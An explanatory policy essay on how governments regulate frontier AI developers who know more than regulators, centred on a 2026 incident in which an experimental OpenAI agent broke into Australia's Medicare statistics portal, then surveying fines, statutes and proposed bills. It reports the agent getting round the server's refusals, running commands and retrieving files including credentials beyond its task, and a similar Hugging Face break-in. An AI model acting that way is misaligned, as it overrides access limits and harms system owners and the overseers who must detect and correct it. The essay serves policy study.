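# Regulating technology developers who know more than their regulators

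## What the developer knows and the regulator does not

To regulate a technology, a public authority sets requirements for the firms that make it and checks whether they meet them. Checking becomes difficult when a firm understands its product better than the authority does. Governments have faced this problem with banks, nuclear operators, aircraft makers and chemical producers, and now face it with frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Economists call this condition information asymmetry, meaning that one party to a relationship knows relevant facts that the other cannot observe. A 2026 breach of an Australian government website illustrates most of its forms.

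On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that ran without the full safeguards of its public products. The model was working as an agent, using software tools to pursue a task over many steps. The task was to find out how much government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions, and OpenAI expected it to use published statistics. According to the company's account, relayed in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the agent instead found a way into the non-public side of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal with aggregate figures on Australia's public health insurance programme. There it ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened anyone's medical records.

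OpenAI says it learned of the Medicare breach only in August. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, in July, the company reviewed billions of earlier training and evaluation runs. Its security team had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August. At 2.42am on 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Agency staff opened the email the next afternoon, confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September. These times come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a reconstruction from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September and said he was deeply disappointed by the delay, according to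 Jose and Thomas's *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (2026). Four days later, OpenAI apologised for the intrusion and its handling of it in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

### The gaps between firm and regulator

For at least 29 days, from 12 August to 10 September, OpenAI held a fact that the Australian government needed and did not know to ask for. This is a case of hidden information, like that of an insurer whose applicant does not disclose a known illness. The email gave the government some of the missing information, but not all of it. OpenAI told Services Australia that its review had found no evidence that the model had reached credentials, such as passwords and keys, and a briefing to the responsible minister on 18 September repeated this. Yet the later company statement, as IT-Online relays it, lists credentials among the things that the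 agent retrieved. The company may have learned more in between, but the minister's briefing still relied on the developer's description of events, which later changed.

In frontier AI, the information that developers have and regulators lack is usually about the models themselves. A developer that tests an unreleased model's skill at breaking into computer networks, for example, knows the score, the method and the failed runs. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, examined what regulators would learn about models that a company uses only in-house. Even the two American state laws that address such use most directly, in California and New York, require developers to submit only summaries of their risk assessments, not the evaluation data. Officials with the power to demand more can use it only if they already know what to ask for and from whom. Kwon and Casper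 point out that this is circular, because a regulator may need certain facts to establish that a system falls under its authority, but cannot compel the developer to disclose them until it has established that authority.

Hidden action is conduct that nobody outside the firm sees. In insurance, the equivalent is a policyholder who drives less carefully once covered. For a frontier developer, the plainest example is whether staff follow the company's own safety procedures when they use a powerful model internally. Developers often keep "helpful-only" versions of their models, which comply with any request, for research, and they may let internal systems change code or start training runs. Internal use doesn't produce the user complaints, press reports and outside research that a public product does. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains and connects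 to new tools every day through February. By March its abilities may differ substantially from those assessed, but if the company classes each small change as immaterial, it has no duty to tell anyone before the next scheduled report.

Test results and conduct call for different remedies. A firm can hand over a test result once, but conduct continues after the report, and a firm can be careful in the week of the inspection. Observing conduct takes something more like the oversight of American nuclear plants, which Kwon and Casper offer as a contrast. Government inspectors there work on site with real-time monitoring data. Outsiders also miss conduct that they could have seen. The Medicare agent was acting on a government server, and Services Australia later checked the activity in its own logs against OpenAI's notification. Albanese said that investigators would ask why government systems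 had failed to detect the intrusion in June.

The expertise gap arises when a regulator has the facts but lacks the skill to interpret them. By 18 September Services Australia had the email, a confirmed vulnerability and its own logs. It rated the incident "low impact" and advised the minister that it had no regulatory implications. The rating was reasonable enough as a judgement about data, since Albanese said in November that the direct implications were minor. But it did not account for the behaviour of the agent, which had worked around the server's refusals although nobody had asked it to break in. The agency's security staff treated the email only as a vulnerability report. Nobody brought in the AI Safety Institute, the government's own body of AI specialists, until 19 September, after a ministerial aide had asked by text message whether the agency had done so. Part of the problem was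 that the email did not go first to these specialists, who might have read it differently.

The same gap in knowledge affects how officials interpret a developer's test results. Suppose a model fails to produce a working cyberattack in a hundred attempts. The model may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor instructions and too little time. An official needs experience of such tests to tell which. More paperwork doesn't help an official who lacks that experience, and may make the important page harder to find. Peter Wills, a legal scholar who proposes supervising AI companies, concedes in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* that government and industry differ starkly in technical expertise and pay. Australia has since announced plans for independent testing of models. Prins Ralson, chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology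 workers, responded by asking, "Where are those people in the plan?", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

### When the developer does not know either

Information asymmetry exists only when one party has the information. According to OpenAI, for up to 54 days between 19 June and the August review, nobody at the company or in Canberra knew that the agent had broken into a government system. The record of the break-in was among billions of other runs, and nobody had read it.

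A duty to disclose cannot fix this, because it only moves facts from a party that has them to a party that lacks them. The government learned of the breach 83 days after it happened. If Australian law had required notice within 72 hours of discovery, and OpenAI had just met that deadline, the government would have learned about 26 days sooner, but the 54 days before discovery would have been unaffected. A duty to report only what a firm has found can even make matters worse, because it gives the firm a reason not to look. OpenAI looked because the Hugging Face incident had already embarrassed it.

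A developer may be unaware of a model's behaviour because it has not examined evidence it already holds, or because no available test would reveal the behaviour. In June, OpenAI had the evidence in its records but had not examined it. A regulator can address this by requiring firms to monitor their agents and search their logs, or by making them liable for the failure. A rapid review by Australian government agencies suggested liability in November 2026, through a "failure to prevent" offence for a company that did not take reasonable steps to stop its AI model's harmful conduct. The cybersecurity minister, Tony Burke, said there should never be an argument that someone "didn't know the computer was loaded". But when no available test would reveal the behaviour, ordering a more thorough search does not help. The remaining options are to pay for better tests or to limit what a model may do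 while its behaviour is still uncertain. Telling the two cases apart also requires technical expertise, which regulators have less of than developers.

### Obeying the rule and achieving its purpose

Compliance is conduct that meets a requirement from outside the firm, whether a rule in a statute, an order to one company or an undertaking the company has given to officials. A firm can comply with a requirement and still fall far short of its purpose, as the Medicare case shows.

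No specific rule required OpenAI to report the breach. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic told parliament in October that they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that the decision was then at their discretion. (Whether the break-in itself violated criminal law is a separate question. Albanese gave no direct answer when asked in November whether the company had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.) If a statute had required developers to notify the affected agency within 30 days, counted from 12 August, the email of 10 September would have met the deadline with a day to spare. But that email sat unread in a tip-off inbox while the vulnerable portal stayed online for another five days. OpenAI would have complied with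 the rule, even though the purpose of such a rule is to let the agency repair the hole.

Developers also sometimes break a rule while serving its purpose, as when one fixes a dangerous fault within hours of finding it but files the paperwork a week late.

The more a developer knows that its regulator does not, the less closely rules match their purpose. Officials can only enforce what they can observe, so they write rules about documents, deadlines and test scores, and the firm knows better than they do how loosely these track the danger. For example, the in-house system that drifts from January to March remains compliant throughout under the company's own definition of an important change. Lawmakers can write the purpose into the rule, for instance with a duty to keep catastrophic risk acceptably low, so that the firm cannot comply without meeting that purpose. But someone in government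 must still decide whether the risk is acceptably low, using whatever skill and evidence the government has.

### Command and influence

Regulators can get a better-informed firm to comply in broadly two ways. A command hierarchy governs through binding rules and orders, backed by inspection and penalties. An influence network governs through continuing relationships, such as trade associations, advisory bodies and private contact with officials, in which each side gains something it could lose. Both are what sociologists call ideal types, deliberately pure models that are useful for describing real arrangements, which nearly always mix the two.

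| | Command hierarchy | Influence network |
|---|---|---|
| What makes the firm comply | Fear of a penalty or of losing permission to operate | The value of good relations with officials and other firms |
| What the regulator must be able to observe | A breach, clearly enough to prove it | Signs of bad faith, clearly enough to act on a suspicion |
| How information flows | Upwards, on demand, in a form that the regulator sets | In both directions, by choice, often informally |
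| What happens when the firm refuses | Orders, fines, court proceedings, finally closure | Officials and peers withdraw cooperation, early warnings and goodwill |

A regulator's information affects compliance through the chance that it catches a firm's misconduct. Suppose a firm cares only about money and compliance costs it *c*. Under command, the firm complies when *c* < *p* × *F*, where *p* is the chance that the regulator detects and proves a breach and *F* is the penalty. If compliance costs $10 million and the regulator detects and proves one breach in ten, the fine must exceed $100 million. In a network, the firm complies when *c* < *q* × *V*, where *q* is the chance that officials notice bad faith and *V* is what the relationship is worth to the firm.

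Hidden action lowers both *p* and *q*, so both types have this problem, but they differ in what they can do about it. A legislature can raise the fine, *F*, to offset a low chance of detection, at least until the fine exceeds what the firm could pay. It cannot set *V*, the value of the relationship to the firm. However, *q* may well be higher than *p*, because a suspicion that would fail in court is enough to strain a relationship. Officials also value the relationship, though, which weakens any threat to end it.

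Australia's position in September 2026 came close to a pure influence network, though this was mostly not deliberate. OpenAI chose when to notify officials and offered to brief the agency's security teams. Officials needed the company's help to understand what its model had done, and the agency's head of cybersecurity wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything about the breach without the other's consent. The prime minister responded by conveying "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The government's November plans move towards command by giving a regulator the power to impose "significant penalties" on companies that fail to report incidents rapidly or that refuse independent checks of their models. Legislation is due to reach parliament in 2027.

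The same instrument can be mandatory in one jurisdiction and voluntary in another. Many frontier developers publish a safety framework, a document that sets out how the company assesses severe risks, which findings trigger stronger safeguards and who decides. California and New York legally require large developers to publish one. In Australia publication was still voluntary in late 2026, although it is among six duties that the government has agreed to consider, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, a summary of reporting by the Guardian.

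Suppose that the company quietly stops following its framework. A Californian official can seek penalties but must first show that it did so, with little more than the company's summaries as evidence. An Australian official cannot make the company return to the framework, but she needs less proof to respond. If an employee casually mentions the change, that is enough for her to trust the company less, share less with it and speak against it when it next wants something from the government. The Californian can count on a quarterly summary even when relations are bad, while the Australian may hear far more in a frank conversation, or nothing if relations break down.

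Proposals for governing frontier developers take four main approaches. The first relies on binding rules and orders, and the second on associations, advisory seats and opportunities for firms to meet and persuade officials. Wills argues for a third, continuous supervision by expert officials who can demand non-public information and decide how to act on it. The fourth would entrust much of the checking to private evaluators and an industry-funded regulator. Proponents of the four approaches disagree mainly about whether anyone can make a better-informed firm tell the truth, whether firms' access to officials improves rules or skews them in the firms' favor, whether evaluators stay independent when the developer pays them, and whether cooperation needs the threat of force.

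## The case for binding rules and orders

A pharmaceutical company knows far more about its new medicine than the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does, yet the FDA decides whether the medicine goes on sale. Kwon and Casper point out that the company must submit detailed trial protocols and results before and during testing. Supporters of binding rules and orders think a similar arrangement could work for frontier AI. In their view, a regulator does not need to know more than the firm, as long as the law makes the firm prove its case, requires it to keep and hand over records, and punishes it for lying.

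The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is unclear. Suppose a developer tests whether its new model could help an amateur make a pathogen, and the results are ambiguous. If officials must prove danger before they can act, the developer releases the model. If the developer must prove safety, the model waits until the developer has run better tests, which it can do more easily than anyone else. Delay then costs the developer money, so it has a reason to answer officials' questions quickly and fully.

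Records are useful because staff make most of them before anyone knows which will matter. This makes logs of an agent's actions, the results of failed test runs and the minutes of the meeting that approved a release harder to tailor to an investigation than a report lawyers draft afterwards. OpenAI could reconstruct the Medicare breach nearly two months later only because it had kept its logs.

Proving a lie also takes less technical skill than judging a model. An investigator compares what the company told the government with what its files contain and its staff remember. Lying is riskier for a company when more people know the truth. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, adds to that risk by requiring large developers to run an anonymous channel for safety staff to report concerns, and to give those who use it monthly updates on the investigation.

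An official must still decide whether the firm's evidence is good enough. Checking an argument for safety is usually easier than constructing one, but some researchers doubt that anyone can do either for frontier models. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine a model's future dangers. They fear that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", according to Common Dreams (2026), a progressive American news site. If they are right, a strict burden of proof amounts to a ban, because no developer could meet it, and a lenient one would let developers win approval for dangerous models. The case for binding rules and orders therefore assumes that tests can at least sometimes distinguish safe models from dangerous ones.

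### Three ways to write a rule

Rules require different things of a regulator depending on how they are designed. In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), the legal scholar Cary Coglianese and the political scientist David Lazer sorted rules by the stage of a firm's work they target. A rule can prescribe the measures a firm takes, require an outcome, or require the firm to make its own plan. A legislature that wanted to stop AI agents from breaking into other people's computers could use any of these designs.

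A regulator might require that agents in training reach only the websites on an approved list. An inspector with modest expertise can check that the filter exists. But officials must first work out which measure is effective, which is harder, and they must do so again whenever the technology changes. If agents learn to use an approved site as a relay to the rest of the internet, every developer can comply with the rule while the danger remains.

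An outcome rule would prohibit developers from letting an agent enter a computer system without the owner's permission. Officials would not have to decide how to contain an agent, and each developer could choose the cheapest method that works. But the rule can be enforced only if somebody observes the outcome, and nobody knew about the Medicare breach for up to 54 days. Outcome rules are also poorly suited to rare catastrophes. A developer whose conduct carries a 1% chance of disaster each year has about a 90% chance of avoiding one for ten years, so a clean record is weak evidence of safety.

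A management-based rule would require each developer to work out how its own agents could escape, write a plan to prevent it, follow the plan and keep records. Food regulators use this design. A fish processor, for example, must identify the points where contamination could enter, set limits for each and log its checks. Coglianese and Lazer argued that the design suits industries where firms differ too much for one prescribed method to work for all of them and where officials cannot easily measure the outcome. Frontier AI fits both conditions, which helps explain why its regulators rely heavily on safety frameworks that developers write themselves. Under this design, officials need enough skill to tell a good plan from a poor one and enough access to see whether staff follow the plan.

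The plans developers have written so far leave them a lot of discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and that it was unclear who made the final decision. Several developers measured their risk relative to competitors, which could let standards slip across the industry. Vague wording may be an honest response to technical uncertainty, but it gives developers a legal advantage when they are penalised for departing from their own plans. A developer that promises to pause at a stated test score takes on a legal risk that a rival avoids by promising only to consider pausing. Unless the law sets a minimum standard for the plans themselves, a management-based rule penalises developers for making specific commitments.

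### Principles first, rules later

Legislators must also decide how specific a requirement should be. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a principle, such as that frontier AI systems should be safe and secure, with a rule that developers must test for dangerous capabilities using a set protocol. Specific rules give firms certainty and are easier to enforce, but they become outdated and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator that is unsure which conduct would serve its aim, but they give firms less certainty and cost more to enforce.

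They recommend that policymakers start mostly with principles, have regulators and third parties watch closely how developers apply them, and urgently build the government's own capacity. The requirements would become more specific over time. A few could be rules from the start. Deadlines for reporting incidents are an obvious candidate, since an official can tell that a report is late without knowing anything about AI.

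Schuett and colleagues base their recommendation on seven stated assumptions. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, that many safety practices are still new, that developers are best placed to improve those practices, and that developers' incentives are not aligned with the public interest. They also assume that regulators have limited expertise and information, that regulators are still better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, and that developers can cope with legal uncertainty. They accept that anyone who rejects these assumptions may prefer more rules from the start.

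The third and fourth assumptions are in tension. Principles leave the choice of measures to developers because they know most, even though their incentives are suspect. Close oversight is supposed to compensate for those incentives, but it requires expertise that regulators lack, according to the fifth assumption. It therefore matters whether a government hires experts before it adopts principles. If it adopts principles in its first year and hires experts in its fourth, developers will spend three years deciding for themselves what "safe and secure" means. During that time, a few crude rules might protect the public better, even if some turn out to be mistaken.

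### What the statutes require

The European Union, California and New York have each enacted binding duties for frontier developers. The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

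| | What developers must disclose | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Technical documentation on request; for models that pose "systemic risk", also serious incidents and, under a code of practice that developers may sign, a safety framework and a detailed report on each marketed model | The Commission's AI Office, which can demand documents and test models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
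| California, SB 53 | A published safety framework, a public report with each new model, quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, and safety incidents within 15 days | The Office of Emergency Services receives reports; the attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Nearly the same, but incidents within 72 hours, plus registration | An office in the Department of Financial Services; the attorney general can sue | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

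Both states require a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They place their heaviest duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations.

The largest difference is in what officials can find out for themselves. Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act let the Commission demand information, evaluate a model directly or through experts it appoints, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. The Commission can fine a developer for refusing access or supplying incorrect or misleading information, and the maximum fine is the same as for breaking the safety duties. Because the Commission does not approve models before release, officials still carry much of the burden of proof. They can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation raises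 "serious and substantiated concern".

In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe California's law as an attempt to generate evidence for later policy. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies have the power to verify their claims. But Kwon and Casper found no independent mechanism in SB 53 or RAISE for checking whether a company's account is accurate. California's attorney general can seek a penalty if a company makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or fails to follow its published framework, but in practice the evidence may have to come from an employee. Ziosi and colleagues also think California needs a stronger system of evaluation. Illinois has moved toward one by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, according to Broadband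 Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026).

### How large a fine has to be

Suppose a developer that cares only about money can save $50 million by skipping a round of safety tests. A fine deters it only if *p* × *F* exceeds $50 million, where *p* is the chance of detection and proof and *F* is the size of the fine.

For a developer with $50 billion in annual turnover, the EU's maximum fine of 3% comes to $1.5 billion. That would deter a breach that saves the developer $50 million if the regulator catches more than one case in thirty. A $1 million fine would not deter it even if detection were certain, because the developer would still be $49 million better off. California's limit applies to each violation, and a court might count one episode as several, but it would have to find more than 50 violations for the fines to exceed the saving. In New York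 it would have to find 18, at $1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the others. The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had set maximums of $10 million and $30 million, before Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the lower figures.

The European figure is also uncertain. The 3% is a maximum, and the Commission must keep its fines proportionate. If it typically imposed a tenth of the maximum, it would have to catch one breach in three. The saving may also be much larger than $50 million. A developer with $50 billion in turnover takes in about $137 million a day, so a shortcut that brings its next model to market a week earlier could easily be worth several hundred million. If the saving were $500 million, the Commission would have to catch one breach in three even if it imposed the full fine.

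A fine set as a percentage of turnover has little effect on a developer with low sales. A developer with €200 million in sales and several billion from investors to spend on training faces a maximum fine of €15 million in Europe. In California, it falls below the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties. Such a company might be keeping its most capable model for its own use.

Daily fines, by contrast, grow for as long as the breach continues. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would require covered companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems. Penalties would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). At the lower rate, the expected fine would equal a $50 million saving from non-compliance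 after 25 days if detection is certain, and after 250 days if the chance of detection is one in ten.

Orders can cost a firm more than fines. Suppose the developer with $50 billion in turnover earns a fifth of it in the EU, or about $27 million a day. An order that kept it off the European market for two days would cost it more than the $50 million it saved. An order also protects the public directly by stopping the dangerous activity instead of penalizing it afterwards, though the regulator must still know the activity exists.

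### Models that never leave the company

The main objection to binding rules and orders is a circular problem that Kwon and Casper identified: a regulator can't establish its authority without facts that it needs authority to obtain. The problem is most serious for models that a developer uses only internally. The missing facts include how much computing power went into the model, what it can do and how staff use it.

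Their clearest example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would require developers of advanced AI to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on request. That is far more than California or New York requires. But the department would have to know whom to ask, and the bill's main sanction is a ban on deployment, which it defines as giving someone outside the company access to the system. A developer could breach the duty to cooperate and use a powerful model in-house for years without triggering that sanction. The developer would be at risk only if an employee spoke up or the company eventually released the model.

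The AI Kill Switch Act has a similar gap. It covers systems that companies offer to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The bill might not have covered that break-in, which began inside such a test and involved an unreleased model.

Enacted laws reach further, though their scope is uncertain. California and New York require developers to review their risk assessments before they deploy a model or use it "extensively" inside the company. Neither statute defines "extensively", which could refer to how long the model is used, how many staff use it or how much other systems depend on it. In Europe, the AI Act's reference to systems put into service for a company's "own use" probably covers in-house systems, and its research exemption is narrow, but nobody has tested either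 point. Kwon and Casper note that even if the act applies, the detailed model report is due only when a model goes on the market. For an internal model, officials mostly receive the developer's general framework and reports of serious incidents.

Registration is the main reply to this objection, because it requires developers to come forward. Under RAISE, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York, and renew it every two years. California has no equivalent. An official who later learns of an unregistered developer has to prove only that it qualified and did not file, which takes much less expertise than proving that its model was dangerous. But the register lists companies, not their internal systems, so a developer can register properly without the state learning of its most capable model.

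The EU comes closer to registering the models themselves. Article 52 of the AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks once a model meets the computing threshold for systemic risk, or once it becomes clear that the model will. The deadline can therefore fall during training, long before release. Whether this duty binds a developer that never intends to market the model depends on the same untested question of scope.

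A legislature could close more of the gap by changing what triggers the duty. Kwon and Casper discuss triggers based on what a model does, such as when a company relies on it for important work or lets it reach sensitive infrastructure. These triggers track the danger well, but officials would have to rely on the developer's own description. A threshold for the total computing power a model consumes in use is easier to verify and harder to evade, although it may catch harmless models and miss dangerous ones. A regulator with few experts has good reason to prefer the computing threshold for deciding when to ask questions, and to make the harder judgement about danger after it has the answers.

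### The proposals before Congress

The leading federal bill is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced on 23 July 2026. It would require companies that train frontier models to publish information about those models, write plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The bill's public standard, "adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk", is a principle in the terms that Schuett and colleagues use, and licensed private reviewers would do much of the work of applying it.

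The original bill gave officials few means of acting early. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification and supports the bill, asked for powers to make companies close gaps in their safeguards before a catastrophe was imminent. Trahan outlined revisions on 19 November that would let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards and would create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department. As introduced, the bill would also have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The revised bill would preserve state laws that protect the public more strongly, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports.

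A draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers in October shows how much depends on the burden of proof. To block a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have had to petition a federal court with its own detailed case, separate from any independent evaluator's findings. The court would have decided every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have had to weigh the harm that the order might do to the developer, its users and the public. In effect, the department, which knows less than the developer, would have had to prove its case to a judge who might know even less. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) adds that the department could never have set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, which would have ruled out the move from principles to rules that Schuett and colleagues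 recommend. After the draft leaked, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that the company would revise its language on state law and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other criticisms.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed something much closer to the FDA's arrangement. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) bases its outline for legislation on five principles: risk assessment requirements, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Under these principles, as Common Dreams describes them, developers would have to assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, which would bring in-house models within the law much earlier. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block those it judged unsafe. Evaluators inside each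 company would have access like that of employees. Developers would have to show that they had met mandatory safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

The speed limit concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with less and less human involvement. Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a powerful new model for this purpose. Regulators could extend the period, and Anthropic will try a 14-day version itself, according to the Greek news report *Anthropic* (Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, 2026). A waiting period is a prescribed measure that seems ideal for a regulator with few experts, since checking dates takes no expertise, but it is hard to decide when the prohibited use begins. Developers' staff already use AI models to write code, some of which helps to train the next model, and an outside official could not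 tell permitted work from prohibited work without seeing both.

Critics have called Amodei's proposal too weak and his company, Anthropic, an unreliable supporter of it. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, said the waiting periods would still let AI progress accelerate dramatically. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, agreed with many of Amodei's ideas but pointed out that the only federal bill Anthropic had supported was the October draft. Amodei says he will make legislation on the five principles one of his top priorities.

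None of these proposals was law by early December 2026. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined AI package in December. On 2 December, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) still described states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation. Bills that have not passed will lapse when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, though *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they have not settled how to approach AI. Trahan had released only a summary of her revisions by 29 November. The full text will have to specify whether a developer must immediately obey an order to correct its safeguards, or only after the government has proved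 its case in court.

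## The case for governing through associations, advisory seats and access

OpenAI sent its notice of the Medicare breach to an inbox for public tip-offs. A company that spoke to the agency every month would have known whom to call. Supporters of influence networks cite cases like this. Officials can order a company to hand over the documents they think to request, but they also need to hear about an engineer's doubts over a test, or a near miss that no rule required anyone to report. Supporters believe that the people who know most will share such information, and follow rules they helped write, if they value their relationship with officials enough.

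### What closeness buys

Regulatory capture usually means that regulation has shifted from serving the public interest to serving the regulated firms. In *The Benefits of Capture*, the legal scholar Reiss (2012) objected that people apply the term to almost any close relationship between an agency and an industry, and so condemn the relationship before looking at its results. She argued that a close relationship can give an agency better information, improve compliance, and keep the agency from writing rules that do unintended harm.

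Her main example is air safety. Since 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has promised not to punish airlines and their staff for safety problems they report. With narrow exceptions, the promise does not cover crimes, or problems that an airline discloses because it expects an inspection. In 2001 the FAA wrote the promise into a regulation, which also keeps the reports from public release. Between 1990 and 2009 the agency made reporting agreements with 73 airlines, and one scholar counted about 900,000 reports. The agency had only about 4,000 inspectors for all the planes in the country, so they could hardly have found most of these problems themselves.

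The FAA effectively waived penalties for faults that airlines disclosed, and in exchange it learned of far more faults. Reiss does not claim that this explains the fall in accident rates, which had many causes. But she cites research by Russell Mills that linked the voluntary reports to the FAA's later safety orders, which suggests that officials used the reports.

A firm on good terms with officials has a reason to point out which information is important. A regulator could instead demand the same information and punish anyone who withholds it, but Reiss warns that firms may respond by sending too much.

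In her argument about compliance, she accepts that firms will agree to less than the advocates of a rule want. Suppose a strict rule would prevent 100 accidents a year if every firm obeyed it, but resentful firms evade it half the time, so it prevents 50. A milder rule that would prevent 70 accidents, and that firms obey nine times in ten because they helped to write it, prevents 63. But if firms bargain the milder rule down until it could prevent only 50 accidents, it prevents 45 in practice, fewer than the strict rule.

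Firms can also warn officials about a rule's side effects. A legislature that wanted to protect users' privacy might order developers to delete their agents' logs after 30 days. OpenAI's engineers could explain that the company found the Medicare breach in logs nearly two months old, which such a rule would have deleted.

Reiss gives several reasons why firms might stop short of making a rule useless. A scandal can bring harsher rules. Pilots, who die in crashes along with their passengers, were among the strongest supporters of the reporting programmes. Careful firms also want rules that stop careless rivals from undercutting them.

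Reiss expects closeness between regulators and industry to help most where only the industry has the facts and the people who have them gain from speaking. At an airline, those people are the staff who fly on the planes and the executives who fear a scandal. Middle managers, under pressure to get results, have more to hide. But where only the industry has the facts, officials are also least able to catch a false account, so Reiss wants outsiders to scrutinise the regulator too. Frontier AI has both features. Her article contains no new data, and it describes agencies that closeness corrupted as well as agencies that gained from it.

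### Letting firms argue a strict rule down

Airlines already knew about the faults they reported, but some information, such as whether a proposed safeguard would work, does not exist until somebody pays for a study. Tai points out in *Harnessing Industry Influence* that a firm bears the whole cost of such a study, while the benefit of a better rule spreads across society. Firms therefore do too little of this research unless they expect it to give them a chance to change a rule. If a government bars meetings with industry, or ensures that they have no effect, it removes industry's influence but also loses this research.

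Tai's remedy is to begin with a rule stricter than the public wants and let firms argue it down. Suppose the public wants developers to test each new model for 30 days before release. Suppose also that lobbying usually halves a proposed period, and that firms must produce one useful study for every five days they remove. If officials propose 30 days and refuse all contact, the rule stays at 30 days and they receive no studies. If they propose 30 days and listen, they receive three studies but end up with a 15-day rule. If they propose 60 days and listen, they receive six studies and end up with a 30-day rule.

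Tai accepts that officials could never set the starting point so exactly, but he argues that an approximate one still helps where industry already skews policy by a fair amount.

His best case comes from American hazardous-waste law. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had missed deadlines for rules on waste disposal. In 1984 Congress set new deadlines, and missing one would trigger a ban on all land disposal of the wastes in question. The EPA met every deadline. Waste companies, which had gained from delay, now needed a rule, and they supplied the data to write it. Richard Fortuna, who ran the Hazardous Waste Treatment Council, a trade group, told Congress in 1990 that the EPA could not otherwise have obtained so much treatment data so quickly. His group's members sold waste treatment, so he had reason to praise a law that kept untreated waste out of the ground.

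Tai's evidence from finance is weaker. After the 2008 financial crisis, Gary Gensler led the Commodity Futures Trading Commission as it wrote new rules for derivatives, and he took a harder line than most other regulators. Financial firms held more than four times as many meetings at his agency as at the Treasury and the Federal Reserve. They also won concessions. Gensler wanted traders to ask at least five banks for a price, but settled for two at first and three later. But meeting counts are a crude measure of information, and the agency may have held more meetings because it had 60 rules to write.

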